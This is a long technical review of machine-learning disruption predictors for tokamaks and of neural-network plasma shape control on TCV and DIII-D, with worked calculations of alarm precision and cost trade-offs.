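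In 2019, Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang published a recurrent neural network for predicting disruptions, trained on data from both JET and DIII-D. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM that Gupta tested, can respond to how a plasma has been changing as well as to its present state. Many groups have since used other deep networks for the same purpose.

Learned models can outperform older rules such as the Greenwald limit. Rea's group fitted a density-limit boundary to data from four tokamaks. Outside H-mode, it gave a quarter as many false alarms as the Greenwald limit, and a related model gave half as many in H-mode.

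Vega and colleagues point out that these scores do not capture variation in warning time. On JET, the same predictor's warning times could range from a few milliseconds to about a second, so the control system could not determine from an alarm whether there was time to steer the plasma away from a disruption. One study of JET data therefore combined three predictors, one each for avoidance, prevention and mitigation. Their warning times barely overlapped, which gave the controller a minimum time to act.

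### What the scores count

Researchers usually score whole shots by the true positive rate, the share of disruptions that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate, the share of shots without a disruption that trigger one. An alarm counts only if it comes early enough. The JET and EAST studies described below require 10 milliseconds of warning, and the EXL-50U test requires 15. A longer minimum turns some hits into misses even when the predictor is the same. Studies also use different shots, and some cover only the flat-top, leaving out the ramp-down, when the plasma can be close to its limits.

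Alarms that come too early are a less obvious problem. Under the usual rule, an alarm two seconds before a disruption counts as a hit, even if nothing was wrong with the plasma at that moment. So, as with Gupta's repaired data, a high true positive rate means little without a false alarm rate.

Both rates depend on the alarm threshold, which is the predicted probability of disruption at which the alarm goes off. Lowering it catches more disruptions but causes more false alarms. Many papers compare models without choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen disruptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uneventful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But operators have to choose a threshold, and two models with the same AUC can have very different true positive rates when false alarms must be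 rare.

Spangher, Bonotto and colleagues (2025), in *DisruptionBench and Complimentary New Models*, tackled part of this problem with a common test. The test uses data from Alcator C-Mod, DIII-D and EAST, and has nine tasks that differ in how much data from the target machine a model may train on. They compared a random forest, an earlier hybrid network, a transformer and a new kind of convolutional network. The convolutional network did best when trained and tested on the same machine, with an AUC of up to 0.97 on C-Mod. The transformer and the hybrid network sometimes did better when there was little training data from the target machine. Models that used a longer stretch of past measurements tended to be more accurate.

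### Recorded shots from EAST, JET and ADITYA

An EAST study from July 2026 shows how much a score can depend on the test shots. In *Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a large network on camera images and 11 other signals, then trained a smaller network to imitate it using only the 11 signals. This cut the calculation time from 8.1 to 3.75 milliseconds. Each cell below gives the true positive rate followed by the false alarm rate.

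| Test on recorded EAST shots | Signals and camera | Signals only |
|---|---|---|
| 97 held-out shots | 100%, 2.7% | 92%, 2.7% |
| 668 other shots | 95%, 10.9% | 75%, 10.5% |
| Held-out shots after retraining on a combined set of 1,308 | 93%, 3.4% | 80%, 4.8% |

The perfect score in the first row is based on only 24 disruptions. A predictor that catches 88 percent in the long run would catch all 24 about one time in 20. The 668 other shots included 164 disruptions and better indicate performance on unfamiliar data. On those shots, the smaller network missed one disruption in four. Comparing the larger network's results in the first two rows is also slightly unfair, because its alarm threshold was 0.83 in one test and 0.78 in the other.

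Imitating the larger network halved the false alarm rate. An ordinary signals-only network had a false alarm rate of 21.5 percent, though it caught slightly more of the disruptions in the 668 shots, 78 percent.

The warning times also need some caution. On the 668 shots, the smaller network's average warning was 1.17 seconds, but its training data labelled everything more than 200 milliseconds before a disruption as safe. Real signs of trouble may have triggered some of the early alarms, but others may have been false alarms in shots that happened to disrupt later, and the usual scoring rule cannot separate the two.

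It can also be hard to say what counts as a false alarm. *A procedure for rule extraction from a Self-Organising plasma disruption predictor for JET* (Setzu, Aymerich and colleagues, 2026) arranges plasma states on a grid of 840 cells, with similar states close together. A cell counts as dangerous if it contains only moments from shots that disrupted. One shot that did not disrupt, number 82728, spent its time in the dangerous part of the grid. The operators' notes showed that tungsten had built up in the plasma, so the danger was probably real. The researchers then left this shot out when deciding which cells were dangerous.

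To explain the grid's alarms, Setzu and colleagues trained a small decision tree to imitate the grid using three quantities: how concentrated the radiation is in the core, how concentrated it is near the divertor, and the strength of any locked mode. The tree's output matched the grid's at 98.9 percent of moments in the test shots. The tree makes the grid easier to check, but because the match is so close, it also reproduces most of the grid's mistakes.

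The software ignores any alarm when it marks the plasma state as new, which is risky for a new kind of experiment. It marks a state as new if any reading is more than 10 percent outside the range that a cell covered in training. Ignoring these alarms avoids false ones from unfamiliar data, but it also leaves operators without a warning when they have the least experience. A separate "unfamiliar plasma" alert would be safer for the machine.

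Very short shots provide less data for prediction. Shots in the Indian tokamak ADITYA lasted only about 120 milliseconds, and its operators need to know about a disruption before part of the power supply switches on to extend the shot. *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction in the short pulse ADITYA tokamak* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts the outcome from the first 20 to 50 milliseconds. It summarises six signals with statistics such as the average and the size of the fluctuations, then gives these to a random forest. With 1,178 recorded shots, of which 541 disrupted, the best AUC was 0.87. This means that if one disruptive and one uneventful shot were picked at random, the model would rate the uneventful one as more dangerous about 13 percent of the time. This is useful so early in a shot, but a weak basis for ending the shot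 automatically.

### A live test on EXL-50U

Zhou and colleagues connected a predictor to the control system of EXL-50U, which the Chinese company ENN operates. The predictor uses eight signals, including radiation, density, current and the plasma's position. A server collects them and writes them to memory shared by several computers. Every millisecond, a second server reads the latest data and runs a convolutional network on a 20-millisecond window of the signals. The central control system compares the resulting probability with a threshold and can open a valve that injects a large amount of gas.

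After a short warm-up, the delay from measurement to command was below 1 millisecond in all but three of 10,000 measurements, and those three were only slightly longer. This is easily fast enough, since alarms only counted if they came at least 15 milliseconds before the disruption.

The team trained and validated the network on 802 earlier shots, then tested it live on 160 new ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
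|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 42 | 9 |
| No disruption | 18 | 91 |

The true positive rate was 82.4 percent and the false alarm rate was 16.5 percent. The true positive rate is based on only 51 disruptions, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 90 percent, and even 90 percent is below ITER's target.

Earlier tests on recorded data had produced fewer false alarms. When the team mixed shots from different periods at random and tested on held-out groups, the true positive rate was 84.1 percent and the false alarm rate was 7.2 percent. Zhou and colleagues note that mixing the shots makes the training and test conditions more alike. In the live test, the true positive rate was nearly the same, but the false alarm rate more than doubled. More inputs might help, since the network did not receive locked-mode signals, one of the standard warning signs, because they were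 not yet available in real time.

The evidence for mitigation is weaker. Zhou and colleagues show the effect of gas injection in a separate shot, number 14814, but do not say that the predictor triggered it. The core was at about 9 million degrees before the injection and below 2 million at the next measurement, 5 milliseconds after the trigger. The current began to fall rapidly about 8 milliseconds later. This confirms that the valve acts within the 15-millisecond warning, but there is no comparison with a similar disruption without gas to establish whether the gas reduced the heat or forces on the machine.

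A predictor that triggers gas injection automatically would be harder to score, because the injection itself ends the plasma and nobody can tell whether it would have disrupted anyway. So researchers need shots in which the predictor runs but cannot fire the valve. On a machine like ITER, each missed disruption in such a test could damage equipment.

### Why the disruption rate matters

If 40 of 1,000 shots disrupt, a predictor with a true positive rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent will detect 38 disruptions and miss two. It will also raise an alarm in 48 of the 960 shots that don't disrupt, so more than half of its 86 alarms will be false.

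The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. If a fraction $p$ of shots disrupt, $R$ is the true positive rate and $F$ is the false alarm rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

The same predictor gives very different results at different disruption rates. For JET experiments with the metal wall, Vega and colleagues report disruption rates of up to 80 percent in the plasma type planned as ITER's baseline and about 20 percent in an alternative called the hybrid scenario.

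| Shots that disrupt | Caught per 1,000 shots | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ITER target) | 9.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 4% | 38 | 2 | 48 | 44% |
| 20% (JET, hybrid) | 190 | 10 | 40 | 83% |
| 80% (JET, baseline) | 760 | 40 | 10 | 99% |

When 80 percent of shots disrupt, nearly every alarm is correct, but this is weak evidence that the predictor works, since an alarm in every shot would also be right 80 percent of the time. The main problem is the 40 missed disruptions, which equal the total number of disruptions in the 4 percent example. At ITER's target disruption rate, misses are rare and false alarms become the main problem, since operators would soon learn that five in six alarms are false.

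The EXL-50U predictor's precision was 70 percent, partly because about a third of the test shots disrupted. If only 4 percent of shots had disrupted, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have produced about 33 correct alarms and 158 false ones per 1,000 shots, a precision of 17 percent.

Better operation can lower the disruption rate. Humphreys and colleagues report that the rate in one family of DIII-D plasmas fell from about 10–15% to below 1–2% between 1997 and 2009, as the operators gained experience and improved control. If JET's baseline rate fell by a similar factor, roughly ten, the same predictor would miss about four disruptions instead of the 40 in the table.

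The false alarm rate per shot also depends on how long the shots last, so a rate measured on short shots is a poor guide to how a predictor would perform in a power plant, where a plasma may run for hours. If a predictor raises a false alarm in 5 percent of short shots and the risk stays constant over time, a shot 40 times longer would have an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm. For long pulses, false alarms per hour would be a more useful measure.

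### Is a miss worse than a needless shutdown?

A missed disruption mainly endangers equipment, and repairs can stop the machine for a long time. A false alarm ends the shot early, which in a power plant would reduce electricity output. It may also cause some damage, because mitigation ends the plasma abruptly and puts its own heat and forces on the machine. Vega and colleagues therefore argue for minimizing both kinds of error.

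Some trade-off is unavoidable, and a simple calculation shows how to choose. Let $L$ be the extra cost of a disruption without mitigation, compared with one that the system mitigates, and let $C$ be the cost of a needless shutdown. If the estimated probability of a disruption is $q$, firing the system is worthwhile when

$$qL > (1-q)C$$

If missing a disruption is 100 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the system should trigger a shutdown whenever the predicted probability of a disruption is above about 1 percent. This assumes that the predictor's probabilities are accurate and that waiting for more evidence would not help.

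Suppose that lowering the threshold raises the true positive rate from 95 to 99 percent but also raises the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent. With 40 disruptions in 1,000 shots, the change prevents 1.6 misses and adds 144 needless shutdowns, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 90 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. With 800 disruptions, it prevents 32 misses and adds only 30 needless shutdowns, so it is worthwhile even if the two do about the same harm. A threshold that suits JET's baseline experiments could therefore be much too low for a machine that rarely disrupts.

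Different responses also need different thresholds. A small, unnecessary correction to the density or shape does little harm, so the controller can make one when the predicted probability of a disruption is low and reserve pellet injection for when it is high. A general disruption alarm is enough to trigger the pellets, but steering the plasma away from a disruption also requires knowing which actuator to change. Humphreys and colleagues argue that a useful predictor has to identify the particular problem, such as excessive radiation or a loss of vertical control, and measure how close the plasma is to it.

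## Can a disruption predictor work on a new machine?

A predictor trained on one tokamak can detect disruptions on another, but the good results so far come from predictors also trained on shots from the second machine. One predictor, moved from J-TEXT to EAST and retrained after every EAST shot, detected about 86 percent of disruptions and had a false alarm rate of about 6 percent. Another, moved from EAST to J-TEXT without training on any real J-TEXT disruptions, detected 69 percent and raised false alarms in 45 percent of shots without disruptions. All of this evidence comes from machines much smaller than ITER.

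### Too few disruptions to learn from

A predictor learns the warning signs from past disruptions, but a large reactor cannot have many disruptions without risking damage. Setzu and colleagues trained their JET predictor on 85 disrupted shots and 70 uneventful ones. At ITER's target of one disruption in 100 shots, collecting 85 would take about 8,500 shots. Zheng, Ai and colleagues warn in *Disruption prediction for future tokamak reactors from different perspectives and with different methods* that reactors "cannot provide enough disruption data before they damage themselves".

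A predictor that works well worsens the shortage of disruption data, because when an alarm triggers mitigation, the plasma ends early and nobody can be sure whether the last measurements contained real warning signs. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting the extrapolation capability of disruption prediction to extended parameter regimes*, therefore cut the final 200 milliseconds from every mitigated shot on HL-3 before training. Only unmitigated disruptions leave a complete record, and on a reactor these are the ones that damage the machine.

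### Why signals do not carry over

The obvious solution is to use disruption data from other tokamaks, but the same reading can mean different things on different machines. *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for EAST and J-TEXT. The last row follows from the formula for the Greenwald density, the empirical density limit.

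| | J-TEXT | EAST |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the ring | 1.05 m | 1.85 m |
| Half-width of the plasma | 0.25 m | 0.45 m |
| Plasma current | 200,000 A | 450,000 A |
| Main magnetic field | 2.0 T | 1.5 T |
| Length of a shot | 0.7 to 0.8 s | about 10 s |
| Greenwald density (10²⁰ per m³) | 1.02 | 0.71 |

A density of 0.7 in these units is almost exactly at the limit on EAST but only 69 percent of it on J-TEXT. A network trained on EAST to treat 0.7 as dangerous would raise false alarms on J-TEXT. Researchers therefore divide the density by the Greenwald density and give the network the ratio, which has no units and means roughly the same thing on both machines.

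Another such quantity is the safety factor, the number of times a field line travels the long way round the ring for each trip the short way. At the plasma's edge it is approximately

$$q_a = \frac{2\pi a^2 B_t}{\mu_0 R I_p}$$

where $a$ is the half-width of the plasma, $R$ the radius of the ring, $B_t$ the main field, $I_p$ the plasma current and $\mu_0$ a constant. A low value means that the current is large for the size and field of the machine, which makes the plasma less stable. The formula assumes a round cross-section, so it is less accurate for a vertically stretched plasma, and even a dimensionless number does not transfer perfectly.

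Dimensionless numbers also don't account for differences in timing and instruments. Warning signs develop more slowly in a larger, hotter plasma, so Liu and colleagues took their examples of an approaching disruption from the last 125 milliseconds on EAST but the last 25 on J-TEXT. Sensors also differ between machines in number, position and noise. Engineers usually put each signal on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, but a machine that has never run has no data for calculating either.

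### Predicting with no disruptions from the new machine

Liu and colleagues tried to replace the missing J-TEXT data with simulations. They used NIMROD, a magnetohydrodynamic code, to simulate disruptions in a J-TEXT plasma, then calculated what J-TEXT's instruments would have recorded. The simulated signals were unrealistically clean, so the team split each one into frequencies and replaced the strength of each frequency with its average strength in real EAST data, keeping the simulated timing.

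They tested the predictor on 1,596 real J-TEXT shots, of which 296 disrupted:

| Training data | True positive rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled EAST shots | 99% | 91% |
| The same, after pre-training on unlabelled EAST data | 79% | 56% |
| Simulated J-TEXT signals added | 92% | 73% |
| Simulated signals with realistic frequencies | 69% | 45% |

On EAST itself, the pre-trained network had caught 91 percent of disruptions with a false alarm rate of 9 percent.

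Liu and colleagues emphasise that the simulations raised accuracy, the share of shots classified correctly, from 50 to 57 percent. But a predictor that never raised an alarm would have classified 81 percent of these shots correctly. Between the second and last rows of the table, the true positive rate fell by 10 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 11. Raising the alarm threshold can lower both rates by similar amounts, so this is weak evidence that the network learned anything useful about J-TEXT from the simulations.

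The method may improve with more simulations. The study used few because each takes a great deal of computation, and all the simulated disruptions began with an injection of impurities, which is only one of many causes.

### Adding a few shots from the new machine

Pooling data from several tokamaks can fail because the old machine supplies nearly all the examples. *Transferable Cross-Tokamak Disruption Prediction with Deep Hybrid Neural Network Feature Extractor* (2022) found that J-TEXT samples far outnumbered those from EAST, which made it harder for the network to learn EAST's characteristics. Engineers can instead fine-tune a network trained on the old machine by adjusting some of its weights using shots from the new one.

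Domain adaptation goes further by training the network to represent similar plasmas from both machines in similar ways. This assumes that disruptions have the same mechanism in all tokamaks, as *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation* (2023) acknowledges.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much data from an existing machine help on a new one, using J-TEXT as the existing machine and EAST as the new one. During training, they penalised the network for predictions that contradicted known limits on density and the safety factor. They report one performance score for each test (higher is better), but no separate true positive and false alarm rates.

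| EAST shots used for training | EAST data only | With 1,021 J-TEXT shots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one disrupted) | 0.836 | 0.803 |
| 20 (ten disrupted) | 0.890 | 0.945 |

With only two EAST shots, adding the J-TEXT data made the predictor slightly worse, probably because the network had too little information to match the two machines correctly. With 20 shots, the J-TEXT data clearly helped. But ten of those shots were disruptions, and ITER would need about 1,000 shots to produce that many at its target disruption rate.

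When training a predictor for a new machine, disrupted shots from other tokamaks may be more useful than uneventful ones. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier studies of several machines found that stable plasmas look different on each tokamak, while the warning signs before a disruption follow common patterns. If so, the training set should take uneventful shots, which are plentiful, from the new machine and disrupted shots from other machines. *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks* (2020) reports a test of this approach, with DIII-D as the new machine. The training set contained 4,554 uneventful shots and only 20 disrupted shots from DIII-D, plus 2,993 disrupted shots from Alcator C-Mod and EAST.

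### Starting from the first discharge

An anomaly detector can train on normal plasma alone, without any disruption data. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024), Ai, Zheng and colleagues trained such a model on J-TEXT and moved it to EAST. The model raises an alarm when it reconstructs a slice of data badly. If disruption data are available, it is also trained to reconstruct them badly.

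The errors for one EAST shot, which ended in a vertical displacement event, show how quickly the model adapts:

| EAST shots used for training | Average error, normal plasma | Average error before the disruption | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 | 33.2 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 19.8 | 85 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 9.4 | 138 |

Even with no EAST training, the error rose about twentyfold before the disruption. But the normal error also changed by a factor of more than 20 between the first and last rows, so no fixed alarm threshold would suit both. Ai and colleagues therefore retrain the model after every shot, giving recent shots more weight, and calculate a new threshold from the last one:

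$$T_{i+1} = \max\left(2\bar{x}_i,\ \bar{x}_i + 8s_i\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ and $s_i$ are the average and standard deviation of the error during the normal part of shot $i$. The program adjusts this threshold again if the next shot starts with a very different error.

The team tested the method by replaying 350 recorded EAST shots in order. Starting from scratch, it detected 85.88 percent of disruptions at least 20 milliseconds in advance, with a false alarm rate of 6.15 percent. A model trained on plenty of EAST data had detected 86.00 percent, with a false alarm rate of 3.50 percent. The misses were all alarms that came too late, except for a few that came at the very start of a shot.

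The phrase "from the first discharge" needs some qualification. On the first EAST shot, normal plasma differed so much from the model's training data that the alarm went off at once. The software then raised its threshold so that the second shot could run. On a real machine, someone would have to decide that the first alarm was false before trying again. The published rates also cover the whole sequence of shots, and the model had trained on hundreds of EAST shots by the end, so they are weak evidence of how well it protects the machine in its first week.

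The replay was also easier than a real start-up because the 350 shots came from 2015 to 2019, when EAST had already been running for years with working instruments and experienced operators. The shots did include one abrupt change, when EAST reversed its main magnetic field around shot 201. The reconstruction error for normal plasma jumped, then settled again as the model retrained.

Ai's model raises an alarm when the plasma is very unfamiliar, whereas the JET predictor ignores alarms in that situation. On a new machine, Ai's model could stop many harmless shots.

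### HL-3, a machine that keeps changing

HL-3 is a better test of a real start-up because its researchers developed a predictor while the machine was still below its design current of 2.5 to 3 million amperes. An early version used only 44 shots from the machine, then called HL-2M, together with data from J-TEXT and an older Chinese tokamak, HL-2A. *An interpretable, transferable and real time disruption predictor in HL-2A* describes that version's outputs only as reasonable.

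*Implementing deep learning-based disruption prediction in a drifting data environment* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor trained on data from HL-3's first two campaigns. The predictor had an AUC of 0.940 on 72 disrupted and 240 uneventful shots from a later campaign. Prediction was difficult mainly because the causes of disruptions and the available instruments kept changing as the operators tried new plasmas. Artificial variations of the training data, placeholders for missing channels and a new network design together raised accuracy by up to 20 percent.

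The new design first forecasts the plasma's current, shape and density 20 milliseconds ahead. A second network then takes the difference between the forecast and the actual values as its input. The reasoning is that a current may be dangerous if it stops responding to the coils as expected, while a value of 1 million amperes is not dangerous in itself. The forecaster also has to handle unfamiliar plasmas, though the team says one or two shots in the new conditions are enough to correct it.

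The team trained predictors on shots below 520,000 amperes and tested them at progressively higher currents, up to 1.7 million. The ordinary network became much worse as the current rose, while the forecasting version declined more slowly. When the team instead extrapolated to higher stored energy, performance held steady at first and then dropped sharply, possibly because the plasma had entered H-mode. An operator who raised the energy in small steps might therefore see no sign of a problem until the predictor had become unreliable.

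The predictor has also controlled HL-3's protective systems during experiments. In a series of high-pressure plasmas, it could trigger gas injection and was correct in 21 of 22 valid shots (95.5 percent). That figure combines disrupted and uneventful shots, so it can't be used as a true positive rate or a false alarm rate. With so few shots, the long-run accuracy could plausibly be below 80 percent.

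In an earlier campaign, the machine raised its maximum plasma current from 1.15 million to 1.6 million amperes. During that campaign, an alarm from the predictor started a rapid ramp-down of the current instead of gas injection, to avoid disturbing the wall before the next shot. In shot 6893, impurities built up and the predictor triggered the ramp-down. The plasma still disrupted, but at 0.9 million amperes instead of the expected 1.4 million. Because the energy in the current's magnetic field grows with the square of the current, the disruption released about 40 percent as much magnetic energy as it would have at 1.4 million amperes.

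### SPARC's plan: physics first

SPARC's designers have given it a disruption budget, like the one Lehnen proposed for ITER, and want a warning system ready on the first day of operation. *Development and preliminary calibration of an off-normal warning system for SPARC* (Saperstein, Sweeney and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to begin with simple physics-based rules and add learned models once there are enough data. The rules should be more reliable at first, and when one fails, engineers can see why and adjust it.

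The system has a separate module for each kind of trouble, such as a build-up of impurities, a vertical displacement or a locked mode. Each module watches a few relevant quantities and gives points to each reading:

$$\text{points} = 100\,w\,(1-F)^s$$

$F$ is the false alarm rate if that reading alone were the alarm limit. The weight $w$ sets how much the quantity matters, and $s$ sets how quickly its points fall as $F$ rises. If $w$ and $s$ are both 1, a reading with a false alarm rate of 5 percent earns 95 points. The module adds up the points and gives a warning when the total passes a threshold. Depending on the warning, the control system can steer the plasma, ramp it down or fire the mitigation system.

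The team calibrated two modules on data from Alcator C-Mod. The impurity module compares the plasma's stored energy with the power it radiates, and detected about 85 percent of events with a false alarm rate of about 12 percent. The vertical displacement module uses the plasma's height error and speed, and detected all the events with a false alarm rate of about 1 percent. Both gave short warnings because these events develop quickly on C-Mod, but the team expects them to develop more slowly on SPARC.

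The thresholds are chosen to limit the total load on the machine. Let $P$ be the share of shots that would disrupt, $R$ the true positive rate, $F$ the false alarm rate and $f$ the share of the load that remains after mitigation. If a false alarm causes the same load as a mitigated disruption, the average load per shot, relative to one unmitigated disruption, is

$$D = P\left[1-(1-f)R\right] + (1-P)fF$$

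Saperstein and colleagues use 0.1 for both $P$ and $f$ as an example. Without any warnings, $D$ is 0.1. If every disruption were as predictable as the impurity events on C-Mod, $D$ would fall to 0.034, and a perfect predictor would lower it to 0.01. Nearly a third of the 0.034 would come from false alarms, so reducing them would also help protect the machine.

SPARC has no data yet, so the team also simulates faults in a virtual version of the machine and uses the results to tune the thresholds. The impurity module gave reasonable results in its first simulated test, but the physics was not yet realistic enough to set SPARC's actual thresholds. The plan still includes learned models. *Research in support of the SPARC Off-Normal Warning System*, a conference abstract from November 2025, reports that a general machine-learning predictor caught every disruption during C-Mod's current ramp-up,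 with 6 percent false positives.

### ITER's plan: gather data behind a temporary wall

ITER's current schedule makes it easier to collect early data. Under the old plan, the first plasma would have been a brief test at 100,000 amperes, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. The new plan begins with a full research phase. Loarte, Pitts and colleagues (2025) give its goals as reaching 15 million amperes without H-mode, commissioning the disruption mitigation system and then demonstrating H-mode in deuterium.

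During this phase ITER will have a temporary tungsten wall without water cooling. *Plasma-wall interaction impact of the ITER re-baseline* explains that this wall lets operators gain experience with disruption mitigation without endangering the complex water-cooled panels they will install later. Operators will therefore be able to tolerate some disruptions, and they can use the records to train a predictor.

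At 15 million amperes, the plasma current in these early shots will already have its full magnetic energy, so a disruption can exert large forces. But the plasma will hold less heat than in later high-performance operation, and a predictor will have to extrapolate to those conditions.

Data from other machines may help predict disruptions in a new machine's high-performance shots from its low-performance ones. Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Scenario adaptive disruption prediction study for next generation burning-plasma tokamaks*. Ai and colleagues report that adding high-performance shots from existing tokamaks improved the predictions in such tests. Zheng and colleagues found that even ten shots from the highest range of currents improved a predictor in that range, when they weighted each miss by the damage it would do. They chose ten relatively mild shots, which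 suggests that operators might not need data from a machine's worst disruptions to prepare for them.

### Does success on small machines carry over to a reactor?

Successful transfer between J-TEXT and EAST is evidence that some warning signs are common to different tokamaks. This is physically plausible because a plasma that drifts vertically or radiates too much heat is at risk of disrupting on any machine. But EAST's typical current is only a little over twice J-TEXT's, while ITER's will be more than 30 times EAST's. In the HL-3 tests, performance fell as the current roughly tripled on a single machine, which is a reason to doubt that a predictor could handle the larger increase from EAST to ITER without retraining.

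A reactor plasma will also differ from those in today's machines because fusion will supply most of its heat. Fusion of deuterium and tritium produces fast helium nuclei, called alpha particles, which carry a fifth of the fusion energy and heat the plasma as they slow down. ITER aims for ten times as much fusion power as external heating power. The alpha particles would then supply twice as much heat as the external beams and microwaves, so operators could directly turn down only about a third of the heating. J-TEXT, EAST, HL-3, DIII-D and C-Mod have never produced such a plasma, so their data cannot show how its disruptions begin. Liu and colleagues list alpha heating and different patterns of impurity build-up as possible new causes of disruptions.

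Predictors that look for unexpected behaviour could in principle detect disruptions whose causes were absent from their training data. But a healthy self-heated plasma will also be unfamiliar at first, as normal plasma was after EAST reversed its magnetic field, so these predictors might raise alarms for healthy plasmas too. SPARC may provide the first useful data on this, because its designers are aiming for a fusion output of up to 11 times the heating power and it should run years before ITER starts using tritium.

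## Can a neural network control the magnets?

Neural networks can control the magnets on today's research machines for short periods. They have commanded the shaping coils on TCV, DIII-D and HL-3 for up to about three seconds at a time, usually keeping the plasma's edge within a centimetre or two of the target. A conventional controller started the plasma in every case. In one early test, a network held the plasma well but strained the machine, because its training reward was based on the plasma and did not include the forces on the coils.

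### What the network replaces

Conventional control starts with equilibrium reconstruction. The code looks for a solution of the Grad–Shafranov equation, which expresses force balance in a plasma that is the same all the way round the ring:

$$R\frac{\partial}{\partial R}\left(\frac{1}{R}\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial R}\right)+\frac{\partial^2\psi}{\partial Z^2} = -\mu_0R^2\frac{dp}{d\psi}-F\frac{dF}{d\psi}$$

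Here $R$ is the distance from the machine's central axis and $Z$ is the height. The flux $\psi$ is constant on each magnetic surface, so a map of $\psi$ shows the surfaces. The plasma pressure is $p$, and $F$ is $R$ times the magnetic field running the long way round the machine. The left side is proportional to the current flowing in that direction at each point, so the equation gives the current needed to balance the pressure.

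Because $p$ and $F$ depend on the unknown $\psi$, the code has to start from a guess and refine it. According to Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), real-time codes take 1 to 2 milliseconds for each reconstruction.

Feedback controllers then act on the errors. Most are PID controllers, which calculate a command $u$ from the error $e$, its accumulated total and its rate of change:

$$u = K_p e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\frac{de}{dt}$$

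Engineers tune the three gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$. On DIII-D, one set of these controllers commands 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second, and a separate vertical loop runs 20,000 times a second. According to Duval, Fasoli and colleagues (2023), engineers must choose which coils will control each quantity, calculate the coil currents and voltages in advance, and design and tune the feedback controllers. A substantially different plasma shape requires repeating much of this work.

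### Training a controller with a reward

In 2022, the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center at EPFL, which operates TCV, published an experiment in which one network did all of this work. As early as 1995, researchers had used a small neural network to estimate a plasma's position for feedback control, but the new network commanded the coils itself.

Ten thousand times a second, the network receives readings from 34 loops and 38 magnetic probes, along with the coil currents and the control targets. Within 50 microseconds, it returns a voltage for each of TCV's 19 control coils. No separate step reconstructs the plasma's shape, so any estimate of it is implicit in the network's weights.

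Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, use a simple reward in later work on DIII-D. For a distance of $d$ centimetres between the actual and requested positions, the score is

$$r(d) = \frac{2}{1+19^{\,d/8}}$$

A perfect match scores 1, an error of 2 centimetres scores 0.65, and an error of 8 centimetres scores 0.1. One score, $r_1$, covers the plasma's edge and another, $r_2$, covers the X-point. The total reward is

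$$r = \frac{r_1e^{-5r_1}+r_2e^{-5r_2}}{e^{-5r_1}+e^{-5r_2}}$$

This formula gives the lower score more weight. If the edge is perfect but the X-point is 8 centimetres off, the reward is 0.11, while a plain average would be 0.55. The controller therefore gets little reward for hitting one target and missing the other. TCV's reward combined more objectives on the same principle.

DeepMind and EPFL trained the controller in a simulator that solves the Grad–Shafranov equation together with circuit equations for the coils, the vessel and the plasma. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. A larger network, called the critic, guided the training by learning to predict future reward. Only the smaller control network ran on TCV.

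The simulator represented the plasma's pressure and current profiles with a few numbers instead of calculating how heat spreads through the plasma. The team randomly varied these numbers and the plasma's resistance within ranges taken from past shots, and added sensor noise and delays. They wanted a controller that would work for any plasma in those ranges, since nobody could know the exact values during a shot.

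Some conditions were hard to simulate. The team ended a simulated shot and applied a large penalty if the shot entered a region where they knew the simulator was poor or crossed an operating limit such as the maximum coil current. Training therefore favoured controllers that avoided both. For example, TCV's power supplies could stick at zero when a coil current changed direction. The team rewarded the controller for keeping currents away from zero, and it learned to request a high voltage when a current had to cross zero.

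These penalties applied only in training. On the real machine, the network's weights were fixed, and nothing in the network guaranteed that the plasma would stay in the trusted region. The team recommended a simpler fallback controller or an interlock for any tokamak that could not tolerate some kinds of disruption.

### The plasmas on TCV

In the first full test, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network after 87 milliseconds. The network raised the plasma current from 110,000 to 150,000 amperes, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 centimetres vertically, created an X-point and returned the plasma to its starting condition. The typical error was 620 amperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape, against goals of 5,000 amperes and 2 centimetres. The reconstruction used to measure the shape is only accurate to about 1 centimetre, so the true shape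 error may have been somewhat larger.

The team then tried harder shapes:

| Plasma | Main challenge | Typical error in the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Elongated | Height 1.9 times the width | 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like | Beam heating and H-mode | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity | D-shaped cross-section facing the opposite way | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake | Two X-points brought from 34 to 6.6 cm apart | 0.65 cm |

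In the elongated plasma, an uncorrected vertical displacement would have grown by a factor of 2.7 in about 0.7 milliseconds, or seven control cycles. The network also held two separate plasmas, one above the other, for 200 milliseconds.

The experiments did not compare the network with a conventional controller given the same tasks. The team thought existing methods could probably have held the two plasmas as well, with a lot of extra design work. They mainly demonstrated an easier way to design a controller. To get a new shape, they changed the targets and adjusted the reward.

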